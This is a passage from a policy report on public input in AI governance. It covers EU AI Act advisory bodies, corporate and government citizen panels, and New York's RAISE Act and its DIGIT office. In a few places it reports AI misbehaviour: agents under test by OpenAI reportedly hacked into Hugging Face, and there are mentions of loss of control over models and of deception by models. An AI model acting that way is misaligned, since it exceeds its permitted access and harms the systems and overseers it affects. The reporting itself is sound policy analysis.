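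In its reply, the European Commission admitted that it had no official figures on whom the members represent. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. A questionnaire in March 2025 suggested that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That would contradict the claim that companies dominate only if the independents really are independent. A self-employed consultant may have technology companies as clients, and the committee does not publish who those clients are. A count of experts also does not measure how much time each can spend on the work, where large companies probably have an advantage.

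The Commission does try to widen participation. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards and found several problems. It also grants about €4.2 million a year, for work on standards of every kind, to groups that represent consumers, the environment, trade unions and small businesses. The small-business group leads the working group on AI risk management, and the trade union confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. Unlike California's payments to consumer groups, these grants do not depend on whether a group's arguments helped.

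Outsiders can comment on a finished draft standard in a public enquiry. The Commission argues that it must refuse access to working documents before then because releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the standards. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman welcomed the Commission's detailed answers but still considered transparency unresolved, according to its *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Publishing each expert's employer and main clients would reveal no draft text, so commercial interests are a poor reason for withholding this information.

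### The Advisory Forum

Article 67 of the AI Act created the Advisory Forum, which gives outside interests a permanent role in advising the Commission and the AI Board. The Board is made up of the member states' representatives. The Forum has 174 members, chosen from more than 700 applicants in industry, civil society and academia. They serve two-year terms and can renew once. EU agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the main European standards bodies.

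The AI Office was slow to set up the Advisory Forum. It finished selecting members nine months after applications closed, and the Forum first met on 19 June 2026. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) points out that there was therefore no Forum to consult in the first half of 2026, while the Commission was preparing guidelines on high-risk systems and the EU was amending the Act. ECNL, which supports civil society organisations and has a member on the Forum, had brought together more than 35 groups and researchers in April to urge the AI Office to hurry.

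The Act requires a balance between civil society, academia, start-ups and larger companies. Only 36 of the 174 members, or about 21%, represent organisations registered as non-profits. This share looks low, but it doesn't prove that the Commission broke the rule, which sets no quotas. Universities and public research institutes may not be registered as non-profits, so the non-commercial share could be considerably larger. But a trade association can be a non-profit and still represent companies. The Commission could settle the matter by publishing a count of members by interest represented and source of funding.

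On 16 November 2026 the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents non-commercial members. Commercial members are represented by Catarina Nunes Santos, chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI software for predicting business outcomes. The two sides therefore have equal standing in the Forum's leadership, however many members each has, which should help when the Forum has to summarise a disagreement.

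The AI Office still has a strong influence on what the Forum discusses. Members give opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. At the November meeting, the AI Office presented the subjects on which it wanted advice, and members chose between AI companions and AI agents for their group discussions. They also discussed the Forum's future work. A body that waits for questions may not be able to object in time to something like the amendment of the Act. Letting a third of the members put a subject on the agenda would reduce that risk. The AI Office could also promise a written reply to each opinion, as French developers must give after a public debate.

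### The Scientific Panel

Article 68 set up a separate body for technical advice, the Scientific Panel. Its 60 experts, most of them academics, advise the AI Office and national authorities on the risks of general-purpose models. The European Commission says that they serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and that it publishes their biographies and declarations of interest. No more than three may come from any one country.

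The Forum and the Panel need different safeguards. A company's representative on the Forum is supposed to argue for the company, so the Forum needs enough members on the other side. The Panel's advice is useful only if its members have no reason to favour a developer. Published declarations of interests let outsiders check this in advance, which they could hardly do when the FDA named committee members two days before a meeting. But in a field this small, some of the best experts will have worked for or with developers, and excluding them all would leave the AI Office with less knowledge than the companies it supervises.

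The Panel can also warn the AI Office about a systemic risk without waiting to be asked. At a special meeting on 9 October 2026, it discussed incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, AI systems that help to improve themselves, and whether people can still monitor what models do. The experts sign a confidentiality declaration before they start, so they can discuss matters that the AI Office could not put to 174 representatives of companies and campaign groups. But the public can't see the confidential evidence, so it has to trust the Panel's judgement.

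### Changing the Act in a hurry

On 19 November 2025, before the Forum had any members, the Commission proposed changing the Act as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The amendments to the Act became law in July 2026 and postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Anyone could respond to a call for evidence in September 2025 or comment on the published proposal until 11 March 2026, according to Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026). But the Commission now also relies on less formal meetings before it makes a proposal. These include "implementation dialogues", which a commissioner hosts, and "reality checks", in which officials ask people how a law works in practice, something that employees of the companies that have to comply often know best.

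The Ombudsman considers these meetings structurally imbalanced in favour of big lobbies, according to ClientEarth's *Ombudswoman keeps heat on Commission over fast-tracked rollback agenda* (2026). ClientEarth, an environmental law group, was one of the complainants in the case, which did not concern AI. Consumer advocates have similar suspicions about the AI proposal. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites a Corporate Europe Observatory report that the text mostly follows the demands of large technology companies, but does not independently confirm this.

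The Ombudsman's case was about earlier proposals on sustainability, agriculture and migration, which the Commission had treated as urgent. In November 2025 the Ombudsman found maladministration because the Commission had not met standards for transparent and evidence-based decisions (Pacheco, 2025). The Commission's rules let it skip a full impact assessment when a proposal is urgent, but it must publish an analysis of the evidence within three months, according to its reply to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman closed the case in June 2026 but still doubted that the Commission's promises would ensure proper consultation. ClientEarth notes that the Ombudsman can make recommendations but can't enforce them.

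This finding is a useful standard for AI law, even though it did not cover the digital omnibus. Urgency can justify a shorter consultation, but not hearing mainly from one side. A reality check with five companies and five organisations that represent the people the law protects takes no longer than one with ten companies. Before it writes the proposal, the Commission could also publish who attended and what they said.

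### The envoy for industrial AI

The Commission has also sought advice from someone with large interests in the industry. In 2026 it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chair of the supervisory board of the German engineering company Siemens, as its special envoy for industrial AI. He is unpaid and will serve until the end of March 2027. He is to write a report on AI infrastructure, advanced AI and its use in industry.

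Siemens has lobbied to weaken parts of the AI Act and was one of the main supporters of excluding products already covered by EU machinery rules, according to Politico Europe reporting relayed in UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*. Snabe also sits on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power for data centres, and the investment fund Temasek, which has digital holdings. Transparency International and other campaign groups listed these positions in a letter to the Commission (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*).

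The Commission's rules on special advisers require the appointing commissioner to ensure "no conflict of interest" between the adviser's duties and outside activities. The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026) quotes this rule. A few days earlier, the Commission had said that Snabe would suspend his participation in several boards, including those of the software company C3.ai and Google Cloud, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). Suspending these roles reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because he still chairs Siemens' supervisory board.

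The campaigners got no reply to their letter. On 10 September the Ombudsman opened an inquiry and asked the Commission to answer them (MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026)). On 12 November the Ombudsman announced a second inquiry, into the appointment itself and whether the Commission followed its own rules (European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026)). That inquiry had produced no finding by late November.

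In its defence, the Commission has said that Snabe's report will be public. But readers won't necessarily learn whom he consulted or which proposals he left out. The Commission has also refused to give several documents about the appointment to Politico and members of the European Parliament. It could publish a log of his meetings while he is still writing, as Japan's nuclear regulator does for its officials, and invite the groups he has not met to send him evidence.

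## Citizen panels on AI run by companies and by public bodies

Citizen panels are for people who have never had a reason to form a position on AI, unlike the EU's Advisory Forum, whose member organisations mostly have one already. Since 2023, AI companies and public bodies have both run citizen panels on AI, using similar methods.

### How a citizen panel works

Organisers usually invite a large random sample of the population, then draw lots among those who accept so that the final group matches the population. For Belgium's 2024 panel on AI, the organisers sent 16,000 invitations and selected 60 people, according to Agence Europe (2024). Matching can't correct for every difference, because people who give up three weekends to discuss AI probably care more about public affairs than those who ignore the invitation.

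Between the briefings and the sessions with experts, members talk in small groups, where a facilitator keeps the discussion on topic and makes sure everyone gets to speak. At the end they vote on their recommendations.

AI companies have mostly used a variant called a deliberative poll, which produces survey results instead of joint recommendations. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford University surveys the participants, gives them a briefing, lets them discuss it and question experts, and then repeats the survey. Participants discuss the briefing in small groups by video. Software replaces the facilitator. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts quiet people and intervenes if someone is rude, which makes it practical to run many groups at once.

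### How opinions change

In November 2025, Meta and the lab organised a deliberative poll of 319 Americans on AI glasses, which Meta sells. A control group answered the same surveys without taking part in the deliberation, which helps to rule out the news as the cause of any change in participants' views.

The results, published by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), show that opposition among participants to glasses that automatically decide when to record rose from 55% to 73%. Support for having no rules on using the glasses in public fell from 36% to 24%.

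Some other shifts are smaller than they look. Support for letting governments decide how people use the glasses in public rose from 32% to 39%, but opposition fell only from 49% to 46%, and the average score barely changed. The share answering "don't know" fell from 11% to 3%, so the simplest explanation is that these people picked a side. A panel can report growing support for a policy even if few people have changed their minds.

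The lab also asked participants in three Meta forums, from 2023 to 2025, whether AI had a positive impact on their lives. In all ten national samples, the share who thought so was higher after the discussions than before, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Participants may have learned about real benefits or responded to a briefing that made the technology sound attractive, and the published figures can't separate these explanations.

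A control group can't isolate the effect of the briefing. Its members get no briefing, experts or discussion, so comparing them with the participants measures the combined effect of all three. To separate out the briefing's effect, an organiser would have to give different briefings to randomly chosen groups, perhaps one by the company and one by its critics. That would be cheap to add to a forum with hundreds of participants.

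The briefing had an unusually large role in the forum on AI glasses. More than half the participants also used a chatbot that could answer questions only from the briefing materials. This limited its scope for making things up, but also prevented it from filling gaps in the briefing. An advisory committee vetted the materials and supplied many of the experts, so a blind spot in the committee could have affected both.

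Governments can also give a panel one-sided material. In 2023 the European Commission brought together 150 citizens to discuss virtual worlds. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed every session and report in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that the organisers played a promotional video in which the carmaker Renault praised its own "industrial metaverse", and offered no critical view of it. A participant was still asking what the metaverse was in the last working group session. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation. Nobody knows what the panel would have recommended after a better briefing, but its members were poorly equipped to ask for anything the organisers had not suggested.

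### The first company exercises

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all commissioned projects based on citizen deliberation, according to *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024). Three of these companies ran the best-known early exercises on AI.

Anthropic trains its chatbot, Claude, to follow a written list of principles that it calls a constitution. In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants could propose rules and vote on other people's. They heard no expert witnesses and held no group discussions, so the exercise was closer to an open-ended poll than to a citizen panel.

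According to *C3AI* (2025), the organisers then selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on the result. The list of contributors in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) shows that staff from Anthropic and the non-profit did the rewriting together. Anthropic therefore helped write the record of what the public had told it, which is the subject of the seventh question on the independence checklist.

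*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles performed at least as well as the one trained on Anthropic's own. It also warns that the process is a kind of majority rule, so a principle that matters greatly to a small group could lose the vote. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, a small change that outsiders can trace.

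OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme, also from 2023, gave ten outside teams $100,000 each to test ways of gathering public views on how AI should behave. The teams designed their own exercises, with different questions and participants. OpenAI did not promise to follow any resulting recommendations. In January 2024 it announced a new team to build on this work.

OpenAI also took part in a separate exercise in June 2023. About 1,000 Americans answered a survey and helped set the agenda for the online discussion that followed, according to a speech published by PDIS, a Taiwanese government office for digital participation. The exercise shows that a company can sponsor a discussion without choosing every question itself.

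Meta held its first forum on generative AI in October 2023, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to Democracy Technologies, the forum's two questions were what principles should guide chatbots when they offer advice and when they interact with people. Participants received a briefing and could question experts. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the participants' opinions, but these alone don't show what Meta did with them. The Behavioural Insights Team, the consultancy that designed and ran the forum, later wrote that its partnership with Meta had produced "strong evidence" for such processes, but it is not the best judge of its own work.

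### The industry-wide forums of 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Stanford lab ran a forum for six companies: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. At the forum, 503 people from the United States and India discussed AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the six companies.

Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives the forum's guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. The second question assumes that agents are valuable. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes the subject as questions "the AI industry is considering" while it develops agents. Having six sponsors makes it harder for one company to tilt a forum towards its own product, but all six want people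 to use agents.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that outsiders helped vet the briefing materials for balance: the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital rights group), the Collective Intelligence Project, and academics from two Indian universities. Some of these reviewers also answered participants' questions. The Collective Intelligence Project was less of an outsider than the others, because it advised the forum and developed its own survey "in close partnership" with the forum, as its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* explains.

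Participants were happy for AI agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to these if the agent had to ask for approval before finishing a task. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. A company could act on much of this advice without waiting for a law.

Meta's account, updated in March 2026, describes the forum as an important step but does not identify any product or policy that Meta changed because of it. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the results "underscore the importance of our key focus areas", which suggests that Cohere saw them as support for what it was already doing. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, has said that more companies will join a second forum in 2026, which will cover a wider range of subjects.

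### Belgium's panel of 2024

Belgium's foreign ministry organised a panel on AI while the country held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The ministry said it chose the subject itself because AI had become "an extremely hot topic". The 60 members met over three weekends between February and April 2024. They were asked how they saw AI developing further in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years.

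Although this was a government panel, Petit and Oleart conclude that it built support for policies that technology companies had already shaped. They call this "citizenwashing". Much of their evidence concerns what the members saw:

- The organisers gave no initial briefing, because they wanted to hear what people already thought and felt about AI.
- They handed out a list of books and films. It included books by Microsoft's president and by the head of Microsoft AI, as well as *Blade Runner 2049*.
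- Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business. Trade unions and digital rights groups were missing.
- The organisers thought that members had been too critical of AI in the early sessions, so they changed the experts for the last one to "re-balance" the discussion.

The last point is the most serious. Organisers may reasonably add an expert to correct a mistake or fill a gap, but if they change the evidence because they dislike the members' opinions, they are no longer finding out what the members think.

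It is harder to prove that the panel was citizenwashing. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups, and they are sceptical of panels that exclude political parties and unions. They found that the panel's final messages favoured private investment and European competitiveness, but some members may simply have wanted these things. The messages also included criticism that a panel set up only to applaud EU policy would not have produced. According to a summary published by Press Club Brussels Europe, the panel concluded that EU policy did not sufficiently address its concerns about deepfakes and the environment. The panel also wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, according to Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024).

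The panel had little chance of changing anything specific. EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel first met. According to *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by Missions Publiques, the consultancy that helped to run the panel, members produced a "citizen vision" in nine messages instead of a list of recommendations. This left the government with nothing definite to accept or refuse. The ministry promised to pass the messages on to politicians and hoped they would inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029. Petit and Oleart trace no particular decision to the messages.

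Missions Publiques lobbied the Commission for a panel on technology and later also helped run its panel on virtual worlds. A consultancy that depends on governments for future panels has a reason to avoid displeasing them, much as a contractor hired by a company has a reason to avoid displeasing that company.

### The UK People's Panel and newer panels

Connected by Data, a non-profit that wants communities to have more say over data, ran the People's Panel on AI without a government sponsor. It convened the panel in November 2023, when the UK government was hosting an international summit on AI safety. The eleven members, chosen at random to reflect a mix of backgrounds, attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events held around the summit, and then wrote recommendations on how to govern AI. Their evidence came largely from the debates at these events, so they heard speakers whom Connected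 by Data had not picked.

Two weeks later, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023), Connected by Data reported that an environmental charity had mentioned the panel in its write-up of an event, and asked readers to send in other mentions. The panel later worked with a research programme called Public Voices in AI, according to UKAIRS, a British AI research symposium. Ministers had never asked for the panel's advice, and it seems to have interested them less than it did researchers.

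Other independent bodies have since run panels. In Ireland, a platform of patient groups, scientists and industry convened 24 people in late 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare. The panel called for strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). In Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center, part of a technical university in Lausanne, held a four-day assembly in 2025, and its members made proposals to politicians and the public. An AI research centre has its own interest in how the public sees AI, although a university is not a regulated firm.

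In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also asked 202 people across the United States, and 52 in Colorado, about proposals in Colorado's AI Act. The topics, listed in the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, included consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI systems to make decisions about people. A regulator could use answers to questions this specific, but the Colorado group was too small for precise estimates, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

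California has gone further with an official consultation, using its Engaged California programme to ask people what they want the state to do about AI's effects on the economy. It planned an open survey for May 2026, followed in June by video discussions among a randomly selected, representative group. The state should report the two sets of results separately, since anyone could answer the survey.

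*Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion article by someone involved in the programme, suggests whether to tax the AI industry as one trade-off to discuss. An AI company would probably not ask a panel that question. The article also claims that an earlier exercise, with more than 900 people affected by the Los Angeles fires, is influencing decisions on underground power lines and building standards. That is encouraging, but officials might have made some of these changes anyway.

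Elsewhere, politicians and researchers are still asking governments to set up citizen panels on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee called for a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to RTÉ. It repeated the call in June 2026, and Fine Gael welcomed this in *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the UK, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly.

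### Whether to release a model

None of these sponsors appears to have asked a panel whether a company should release, restrict or withhold a particular AI model. The companies took their products as given and asked how those products should behave. Even when Meta's forum looked ten years ahead, it asked participants to imagine that AI glasses were already common. Belgium's organisers asked what direction AI should take, assuming that development would continue.

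Part of the reason may be practical, since organisers need months to set up a panel, while a developer may decide on a release within weeks, using test results it keeps confidential. But this doesn't explain why nobody asked the more general question of what a developer should have to show before it releases a dangerous model. A panel could discuss that without seeing any company's secrets.

### Company panels and public panels compared

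The best argument for company panels is that they reach the people who build the systems. If participants want an AI agent to ask before it spends their money, the sponsor's engineers can add that step, but a ministry would first need a law or the company's cooperation. Companies can also afford large samples in several countries. Belgium's panel had 60 members and the UK's had 11, enough for a good discussion but too few to measure public opinion.

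Kris Rose was Meta's head of governance insights during its early forums and now works at IBM. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) argues that companies and governments should use public concern to shape AI, partly because this would "ease anxiety, and boost adoption". That is a reasonable aim for a company, but a regulator has to be willing to hear that people want less of a product.

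The case against company panels is that the company chooses the question and doesn't have to respond to the panel's conclusions. French law requires project developers to respond after a public debate run by the National Commission for Public Debate (CNDP), but no such rule applied to Meta's forums. A company can adopt the suggestions that are easy to carry out, ignore the rest and still tell legislators that it has consulted the public.

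Panels run by public bodies have some of the same faults, as Belgium's shows, but outsiders have more ways to correct them. Voters can remove a government, and a legislature can require a ministry to reply to a panel or to let someone else choose the panel's experts. A regulator can therefore treat company panels as useful research on products, as long as it publishes who paid and who wrote the questions, but it should not take them as the public's view on how to regulate the sponsor.

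### Ways to contest a decision

Even a well-run panel only gives advice. Cohen and Suzor (2024) argue in "Contesting the public interest in AI governance" (*Internet Policy Review*) that people also need ways to challenge decisions about AI. Panels look for agreement, and they may reach it by leaving out some people's interests. Most members may never worry about a harm that falls on a small minority. People also keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, and new problems with it, long after a panel has ended.

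Cohen and Suzor set three conditions for effective challenges.

The first is that people can organise. Most existing rights of appeal are for individuals, such as someone contesting an automated decision about their own case. A group that spots a pattern across thousands of cases often has no one to complain to, and court action usually requires a specific legal breach or injury. Cohen and Suzor want groups to have formal routes into rule-making and oversight without waiting to be invited.

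The second is a separation of powers, so that several people or bodies can check a company and none of them controls everything. One of their examples is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Staff and investors soon forced the board to take him back. The board had great formal power but failed to give clear and persuasive reasons for using it. Cohen and Suzor would prefer a company to be checked by many partly independent groups, such as auditors, safety staff and large customers, who have to persuade one another. Internal critics would also need protection against dismissal.

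The third is information that the company does not control. Auditors should not sell other services to the firms they audit. The public should be able to report incidents directly, and companies might have to answer something like freedom-of-information requests.

Australia's "robodebt" scandal shows why it helps to have several ways to expose government failures. The government unlawfully used an automated system to claim debts from people on welfare. Complaints, a whistleblower, press coverage, class actions, an ombudsman and parliamentary inquiries helped to expose it before a royal commission investigated. A citizen panel on automation in welfare might have warned of the danger, but it could not have made the government hand over documents.

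Organised groups are best at using rights to challenge decisions, which is a serious weakness of such rights. After the EPA issued its rule on wood preservers, litigation by three parties undercut what environmental groups had won through comments. AI companies could use new rights in the same way, and they can afford more lawyers than other groups. Cohen and Suzor recognise that public interest groups lack money and expertise, and think that firms will need to pay for wider participation. A system like California's, where the regulator decides which groups get paid, would be safer than letting each company choose which critics to pay.

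Courts also can't enforce limits that no law has set, as Cohen and Suzor acknowledge, so legislatures would have to write some rules first. More checks also make decisions slower. That may not be worth it for a chatbot's tone of voice, but some delay is part of the purpose when a decision would be hard to reverse.

Panels can hear from people who would never join a campaign or bring a case, and rights of challenge can protect the panels. In Belgium, an outside body could have required the organisers to announce and explain any change of experts, and let members object before they wrote their final messages.

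## New York's frontier AI office and a consultation design for frontier models

New York is setting up the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which could ask a citizen panel what a developer should have to show before it releases a dangerous model. DIGIT will administer the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks that explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their models.

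### DIGIT before the law takes effect

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the Act, places DIGIT in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Most of DIGIT's work will concern "large frontier developers", companies that train frontier models and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

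In September 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026). Gilman used to be general counsel at Theta Lake, an AI security and compliance company. Finance.ua, a Ukrainian news site, reports that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to implement the Act but hasn't said how many people DIGIT will employ.

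Large developers will pay for the office through a levy. The Act divides DIGIT's costs among them "in pro rata shares" but does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, computing power or something else. The levy is less open to industry influence than the US drug agency's fees, which officials renegotiate with the industry every five years. But the department still has to choose the formula, and every developer will have an interest in which one it chooses.

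DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Each large developer must file a statement of its addresses, main owners and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against a company that didn't register, according to The Paypers (2026). The Act allows a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any unpaid levy.

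A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat, for more serious violations such as breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a developer can't escape a lawsuit just by staying on good terms with DIGIT. Residents can't sue under the Act. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James, whose office investigated the fake net neutrality comments, announced a unit to enforce the Act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

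### What the public can report and read

Every three months, a large developer must send DIGIT a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The department's guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each quarter ends, according to the National Law Review (2026). Only authorised staff may read these summaries, and the Act exempts them from the state's public records law. A developer can ask for a different schedule, and the Act does not require DIGIT to announce that it has agreed.

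Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Anyone else can report one too, which gives whistleblowers and outside researchers a route to the regulator. Under the Act, DIGIT must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and it doesn't have to reply. The form has to include the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. Outsiders often won't know about internal use.

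The definition of an incident is narrow. The theft of a model or a developer's loss of control over one counts only if somebody is hurt or killed. The other two categories are harm from a catastrophic risk and certain kinds of deception by a model. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Unless somebody was injured, the attack would probably have to qualify as deception to count as an incident, and that category excludes behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. A federal bill called the FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, even a harmless one, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

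From January 2028, DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and any recommended changes to the Act. The governor's office has called this a public report, although the Act only requires DIGIT to send it to the governor and legislative leaders. Because there are so few large developers, readers may be able to guess which one had an incident, so DIGIT may be tempted to leave out the details that would make the report useful.

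### Public input on the Act, rules and guidance

The Act does not itself require DIGIT to consult the public. DIGIT can adopt regulations, and New York's general administrative procedure law normally requires notice and comment for those, but not for guidance that merely explains the law. As of late November 2026, DIGIT did not appear to have proposed any regulations under the Act or invited comments on its guidance about quarterly filings.

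Companies had a better opportunity to influence the Act itself. The legislature passed a first version in June 2025. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that Hochul proposed to scale it back after lobbying by the tech industry. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she explained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

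The amendment removed a requirement for annual independent audits, which Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* lists among the earlier version's provisions. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the closer match with California's law and looked forward to "continuing our work" with the governor and legislature. But lawmakers also strengthened the Act by creating the new office and lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk from at least 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The industry asked for a weaker law and got one in some respects, but Hochul also had her own reason to want the two states' laws to match.

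### The donors behind the research centre

The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, will help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. Its interim directors are Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, according to Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026). About 80 researchers from across the state will contribute. They will test whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or can produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

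The centre started with $55 million. According to *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, from Governor Hochul's office, the State University of New York provided $25 million, and the other $30 million came from "a group of donors led by Tom Secunda", a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg LP. Hochul thanked the other donors as a group. The university's student newspaper, Pipe Dream, credited the whole gift to Secunda.

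Bloomberg LP mainly sells financial data, so Secunda's money is less of a concern than money from a frontier developer would be. But he has unusual influence. He also chairs the board of Empire AI, the public-private consortium that will provide the centre's computing power. Pipe Dream's *University anticipates $5 million grant for AI research* cites a venture capitalist who said Empire AI was originally Secunda's idea. The RAISE Act exempts Empire AI.

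The unnamed donors matter more, because nobody can check whether they own large stakes in the companies the centre will assess. Binghamton should publish the full list of donors. It should also decide now whether to accept money from registered developers, because the governor's office called the gift seed funding and the centre will presumably need more.

Lack of access to information may limit the centre more than its donors do. The centre can study only what AI companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. The Act lets DIGIT pass confidential reports to "other governmental entities", but it is unclear whether a centre at a state university would qualify as one.

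### California, Illinois and the White House accord

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and gives the public much the same role. People can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports and "may review" everyone else's, according to the text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The office will publish anonymised information every year from 2027. The state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, according to a California Legislature analysis, and a consultation could inform that recommendation.

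To address opponents' concerns, California's legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, does require independent audits. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, but doesn't ask residents whether the framework protects them well enough.

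The federal government appears not to have consulted the public before making its main agreement with the industry, the voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026.

### Why frontier models are hard to consult on

Some of the most important facts are secret. A company may want to hide a training method from competitors, and a test result may help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The Act lets companies redact both kinds of information from the documents they publish.

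A developer must also publish its transparency report on a new model before or when it deploys the model, so the public may first read about the risks on the day of release. A developer can change its safety framework before telling the public, because it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

The developers hold nearly all the evidence. They run most of the tests, choose which ones to describe and write the quarterly summaries. Narayan points out that they also often use more advanced models internally than the ones they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. An EPA official who doubts a factory's figures can compare them with another factory's permit, but DIGIT has no comparable file on an unreleased model.

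An accident with a frontier model could hurt people anywhere, and New Yorkers are only about 6% of the US population. A panel of New Yorkers can advise their own state's regulator, but it can't represent people who live elsewhere.

### Ways to consult despite secrecy

The Act requires a developer that redacts a summary to describe and justify each redaction, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the missing text for five years. The Act doesn't clearly entitle DIGIT to read that text, though an earlier version gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted documents. Without similar access, DIGIT can't tell whether a redaction protects a real trade secret or hides an embarrassing test result.

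A few vetted public representatives can sign a confidentiality agreement, read the unredacted document and tell everyone else whether it supports the company's claims. They need to be independent of the company and expert enough to challenge it, and the regulator has to pay them, as California does for customers' advocates in utility cases. This method suits trade secrets, but instructions for making a pathogen should stay out of the process altogether, because the representatives only need to know how a model performed in a test.

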